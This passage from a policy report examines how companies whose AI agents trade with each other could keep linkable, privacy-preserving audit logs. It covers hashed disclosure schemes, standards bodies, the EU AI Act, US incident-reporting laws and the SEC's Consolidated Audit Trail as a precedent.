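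Full export gives investigators the most data and lets them answer questions nobody anticipated. It is also irreversible, and Reid and colleagues point out that a company can't control what another company's agent does with data it has received. Full export makes sense within one corporate group but rarely between B and its suppliers.

A could use shared metadata to see where the order went, but not why 200 packs arrived, because the metadata would not include the quantity or unit. B would still have to disclose the name of its supplier, C. B could use a code name for C, but A would then need B's help to contact C.

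With agreed queries, A could ask C which unit it used for a particular order, and C could reply "carton" without revealing a price. Chan and colleagues list approved queries as one way to limit access to agents' logs. The companies have to think of the questions beforehand, and the answers to harmless questions can together reveal confidential information. If A may ask whether C's price is above a given amount, seven yes-or-no answers can identify any whole-euro price from €1 to €128. The companies therefore need to limit the number of queries as well as their content. Refusals can also reveal information, as Reid and colleagues warn about agents' conversations.

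C might also lie in its answers. Zero-knowledge proofs would partly address this, because they show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes using them to audit messages sent over MCP. C could prove that its answer matched a log it had already sealed, but if the log was false, the answer would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

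To allow disclosure after an incident, Sardianos and colleagues propose that each organisation regularly publish a Merkle root, a single hash that covers a batch of log entries. The organisation keeps the entries private until a legal process requires it to release some of them. It can then prove that a released entry was in the batch without showing the others. For a million entries, the proof takes only about 20 hashes, because each one halves the number of places where the entry could be. Organisations should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who knew that an entry contained only a quantity below 1,000 could hash every possible value and see which one matched.

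This approach suits the glove order best, though legal process is too slow and expensive for surplus gloves worth €720. The contracts could instead require each company to release the entries for any order that a customer disputes within, say, 60 days. Answering a few agreed queries about units and quantities would settle most complaints even sooner. The companies would also have to keep the entries for long enough, since a published hash can't be used to check entries that no longer exist. Releasing entries after an incident can't reveal tacit price collusion. Detecting that requires regular data from many sellers, preferably as totals or averages.

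### Surveillance and concentration of power

Records that help investigators can also help anyone who wants to spy on people or competitors. Chan and colleagues warned that agents' logs could expose users' lives. The logs may also be easier to collect than records of what people do themselves, because all of an agent's activity passes through the company that runs it. If the logs shared a format, a government or company that obtained them could read them without converting them first.

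A common format could also give more power to whoever collects the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. A cloud platform in that role could see which of its customers trade with each other and how much. Chan and colleagues argue that a few companies dominate the supply of computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They also worry that important services might accept only agents from certified companies, whose own practices might be intrusive.

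This is a strong argument against putting everyone's records in one place, but a weaker one against common formats. Language models can already translate between different logs, so incompatible formats offer little protection against a determined government or platform, and limits on who can obtain the records matter more.

In decentralised designs, each company keeps its own records and publishes only hashes. Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. They would consider limiting agent identifiers to high-risk services and suggest voluntary standards with free, open-source tools so that people can identify their agents without depending on a large provider.

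Each of these options has drawbacks. If the records stay with the companies, an investigator has to approach each one separately, and any of them can delay, refuse or go out of business. Patterns across many companies also become harder to detect. A data trust gives its trustees some of the power it was meant to disperse. Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards may not reveal malicious use, because those responsible can choose not to take part.

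Independent records also take up storage and computing time. Dai and colleagues kept a second record 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. Sardianos and colleagues have not built their system and don't know whether companies could afford to run it on all their traffic. A firm that buys gloves would probably do better to seal only its orders, receipts and approvals, and delete the rest on a normal schedule.

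## Who sets the formats and what the law requires

Companies A, B and C could settle most of this in their contracts, but companies that have no contract with each other need a published format or an enforceable rule. Several bodies publish formats, though none can make a company adopt one. Lawmakers can, but the main AI laws so far do not set a format for agents' records.

### The standards bodies

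| Body | What it decides | Does it cover records of what agents do? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Names and formats for telemetry | Yes | In wide use, but its AI conventions can still change |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Hosts MCP and A2A | In part, since both protocols mainly cover messaging | Both protocols in use |
| W3C working groups | Official web standards | Trace Context covers the identifiers that link records | In use |
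| W3C community groups | Proposals without official standing | Barely | Drafts |
| IETF | Internet standards, such as OAuth | In several proposals | Early drafts |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Voluntary guidelines | Planned | Identity work under way; no dates for logging |

OpenTelemetry, the Agentic AI Foundation and AGNTCY all belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anyone can propose a change to these projects, though employees of technology companies do most of the work.

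The W3C's working groups can turn a draft into an official standard, but its community groups can only make suggestions. The W3C Community Group on agent protocols concentrates on identity. It wants agents' identities to work like email addresses, so that each platform manages its own accounts but agents on different platforms can recognise each other. Its draft paper lists observability as a requirement, mainly so that people can oversee agents, but doesn't develop a log format.

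The IETF is the most likely source of a standard for audit records that cross company boundaries. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and any outside service each record their own part of the work. Separate record types cover what the user asked for or approved, what the agent did, what it delegated, and how its permissions changed. An "audit context" travels with each request and links the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz think Trace Context could be the basis for this context, but only if somebody extends it to carry identity, delegation and authorisation data.

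One of their examples is a purchasing agent that manages stock for weeks while its permissions change. For the glove order, the design would preserve a record of the permission the manager granted and how each agent used it. C would also record the call as its server received it, rather than as B's agent described it, but that record would still contain only the number 20.

The proposal has no official standing, because anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. Kühlewind (2026) asked in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* for a session to discuss a working group on the subject, and the IETF put one on the agenda for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed half an hour to discuss the group's scope and ruled out presentations of particular solutions.

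At least two other drafts compete with this one. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. Hood (2026) proposes a log whose operator signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record. All three date from May, and IETF drafts expire after six months unless somebody updates or replaces them.

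Participants at an IETF meeting in July were far from agreement about a proposed working group on agent communication. In non-binding shows of hands recorded in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), they favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The minutes also record 137 people willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 willing to implement the result. One participant pointed out that MCP and A2A already manage context at the Linux Foundation, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on an IETF protocol. Another argued that audit trails are worth building only if someone can identify who was responsible for an agent, and that login credentials expire too soon to show this.

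Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than people might expect. That seems right, since one IETF group works on publishers' preferences about AI use of their content and another on authenticating bots to websites. Overlap is worse within a single subject, as the three audit drafts show.

The US government has mostly worked on identity. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention logging. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. A companion paper, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked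 the public, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last longer than one task. It drew about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of work. He and three colleagues have since published principles for managing agents' identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

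NIST has begun to consider logging as part of its work on AI incidents. In March 2026, it listed fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring AI after release. In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they recommended common formats for documenting incidents and discussed how to trace work across several agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revisit its log-management guidance and may establish common concepts for tracing AI systems. The plan has no deadlines. NIST is probably years from recommending a format, and companies could ignore its recommendation.

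### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on AI logs, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

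The Act does not set a log format. It lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Other providers can choose OpenTelemetry or a format of their own.

The duty to keep logs also stops at the company's own systems, because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. Two other articles go slightly further. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of AI tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other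 AI systems. Providers could find this hard to do without the other systems' logs, but the article doesn't give them a right to see those logs.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

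These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed the main duties. According to The National Law Review, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The incident duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

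An agent that buys gloves isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require A, B or C to log the order. That would change if A used the same arrangement to hire nurses, with B's agent finding candidates and C's AI tool ranking them. C, as the tool's provider, and A, as its deployer, would then each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. B's duties would depend on what its agent did. If a rejected candidate complained, the authorities could ask the companies for their logs, but the logs might be in three formats with no shared identifier.

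### Standards for AI logs

European standards may eventually fill in some of the details. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show that it complies in another way.

Two draft standards deal with logs. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, covers only logging in AI systems. In 2025 it had reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft. It describes what a logging system should be able to do and includes an information model, which sets out what log entries should contain and how the items relate. Two companies could follow the same model and still store their logs in different file formats. The European committee's draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight.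 Data Protection Report notes that the postponement gives the committee time to publish its standards.

Like the Act, both drafts start from a single AI system and the company responsible for it. They would help an investigator read C's log, but wouldn't be enough on their own to connect it to A's.

### Incident deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Such incidents are mainly deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in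 damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

California's report is a form for a person to fill in, and it requires only a few items, such as the date of the incident, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Neither law sets a format for the underlying logs or requires other companies to hand over theirs.

The surplus gloves would fall far below both thresholds. Even in a disaster, the duty would fall on the developer of the language model, not on A, B or C, which might hold most of the evidence. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly wouldn't qualify either, since nobody was hurt. Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. But both deadlines are for reports to the state, so the police might still not have been told.

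| Rule | Does it set a format for logs? | Does it reach another company's records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging and retention | No, except minimum contents for remote biometric identification | No, although authorities can ask each company for its own |
| EU incident reports | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | It describes contents, not a file format | No |
| California incident reports | No | No |
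| New York incident reports | No | No |

Ordinary law can reach further. In a lawsuit, a court may order C to disclose any logs it still has. But if C didn't record the unit last month, the logs won't contain it, and a court order can't change that.

### A format that a regulator imposed

In American securities trading, a regulator did impose a common format on competing firms. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index briefly down almost 1,000 points. Exchanges and brokers kept records in different systems, none of which covered the whole market, and regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Less than three weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single record of all trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

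Firms must report every step in the life of an order for US shares and listed options, including receiving it, passing it to another firm, changing it, cancelling it and carrying it out. Each report contains the time, price and quantity, plus codes for the firm, the order and the customer. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

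The method of linking the reports is useful for agents too. The SEC proposed one identifier that would stay with an order from start to finish, like a trace ID, but the industry chose a chain instead. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and when one firm passes the order to another, both report the identifier for that handover. A central database joins the links. If the two reports don't match, the firms receive an error and have to correct it within days, whereas A, B and C have nobody to check their links every day.

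| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The crash, followed by the SEC's proposal |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' detailed plan |
| 2019 | The exchanges replace their first contractor after missed deadlines |
| June 2020 | Brokers start reporting |
| 2024 | Full reporting of customer information begins |

It therefore took ten years to get the first reports from brokers and about 14 to finish the system. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost the industry $2.4 billion to introduce and $1.7 billion a year to run, although firms could save money by retiring older reporting systems. By 2024, the central database alone cost more than $200 million a year.

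Privacy was a problem throughout. The original plan would have put investors' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in one database, an obvious target for hackers. The SEC dropped these in 2020. In 2024, two investors and a think tank sued the SEC, arguing that the mass collection of trading records was an unconstitutional search. In 2025, the SEC also let firms stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, only a year after the customer reporting system was complete. In a separate case in July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement for the system, partly because it allowed exchanges to pass all of their share of the costs on to brokers.

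This precedent shows that a regulator can make rivals use one format and link their records. But the SEC had several advantages that a regulator of agents would lack. Every exchange and broker was already on a register and needed permission to operate, whereas nobody keeps a list of companies whose agents buy things. Trading also has a small set of standard events and units. Everyone in the market knows that a standard options contract covers 100 shares, for example, but C can put any number of gloves in a carton. And the SEC regulates one national market, while A, B and C might be in three countries.

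These costs are also an imperfect guide to what a rule for agents would cost. Much of the expense and most of the privacy dispute came from putting everyone's data in one place. A rule for agents could leave records with the companies and require them to produce the records of a particular order in a published format when an investigator asks. This would be much cheaper, but it would give up the daily check for broken links.

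### Three routes to adoption

Companies could come to use common records voluntarily, because their customers insist, or because the law requires it.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Risk of capture by large vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Months to a few years | Companies that see a benefit | High, because vendors supply most of the people who write them |
| Purchasing requirements | As contracts come up for renewal | Suppliers of large buyers, and their suppliers if the terms pass down | Medium to high, because the largest buyers and platforms set the terms |
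| Legal mandate | Often a decade | Every company within the law's scope | Medium, because large firms can lobby and can more easily afford to comply |

Voluntary standards can change as quickly as agents do, while a law that fixed today's field names could soon leave companies keeping obsolete records. Voluntary adoption already works to some extent, since Anthropic began exporting traces in OpenTelemetry's format without being legally required to.

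The main weakness is that the companies that write a standard may shape it to suit themselves. In 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, began work on standards for purchases made by agents. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication, and people from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. Google and Mastercard supplied the first drafts. Digiday's *Inside the debate over agentic advertising and standards* reports a similar concern among critics in advertising that a new open protocol could shift power between companies instead of spreading it.

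A large company chairing a standards group doesn't prove capture. Large companies have much of the expertise, and a small company can still use an open standard that Google helped to write. The danger for observability is probably in what vendors leave out, since they have little reason to require a field that would show their own agent caused a loss. Reid and colleagues also set out to identify for policymakers the coordination gaps that markets and voluntary standards fail to close.

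Buyers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract, so they can secure the missing fields before anything goes wrong. Payment cards provide a good precedent. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard, PCI DSS, which includes keeping audit logs for at least a year, with the last three months ready to search. The networks require banks to enforce the standard on shops, so it reaches businesses that have no direct contract with the networks. PCI DSS specifies what each log entry must contain, including the user, the time and the type of event, but does not set a file format.

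Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. A could require B to record every quantity with its unit, pass on the trace ID, keep its records for a year and get C to accept the same terms. A hospital chain could probably insist on this, but a small clinic would have to accept whatever B offered. A large cloud platform could use the same bargaining power to make its suppliers adopt a format that worked best with its own products.

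Only a legal mandate reaches companies that would rather not keep records. It can also protect people who have no contract to enforce, such as the shoppers in the price-collusion example. No buyer could have made the whole stock market adopt one format, and exchanges and brokers had no strong reason to adopt one voluntarily. But the Consolidated Audit Trail took so long that a similar project for today's agents might finish after those agents were no longer in use. Heavy compliance costs could also drive out small companies and leave large vendors with a bigger share of the market.

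For ordinary purchases, contract terms look like the best option now, because A and B can adopt them at the next renewal and use an existing open format. The case for a law is strongest where agents can harm people outside the deal. Such a law could set only the duty, such as keeping linkable records of each sale and producing them on request. Lawmakers could leave the field names to a standards body to avoid tying the law to current technology. The AI Act divides the work this way for high-risk systems, but the EU had to postpone the duties while the standards were still unfinished.
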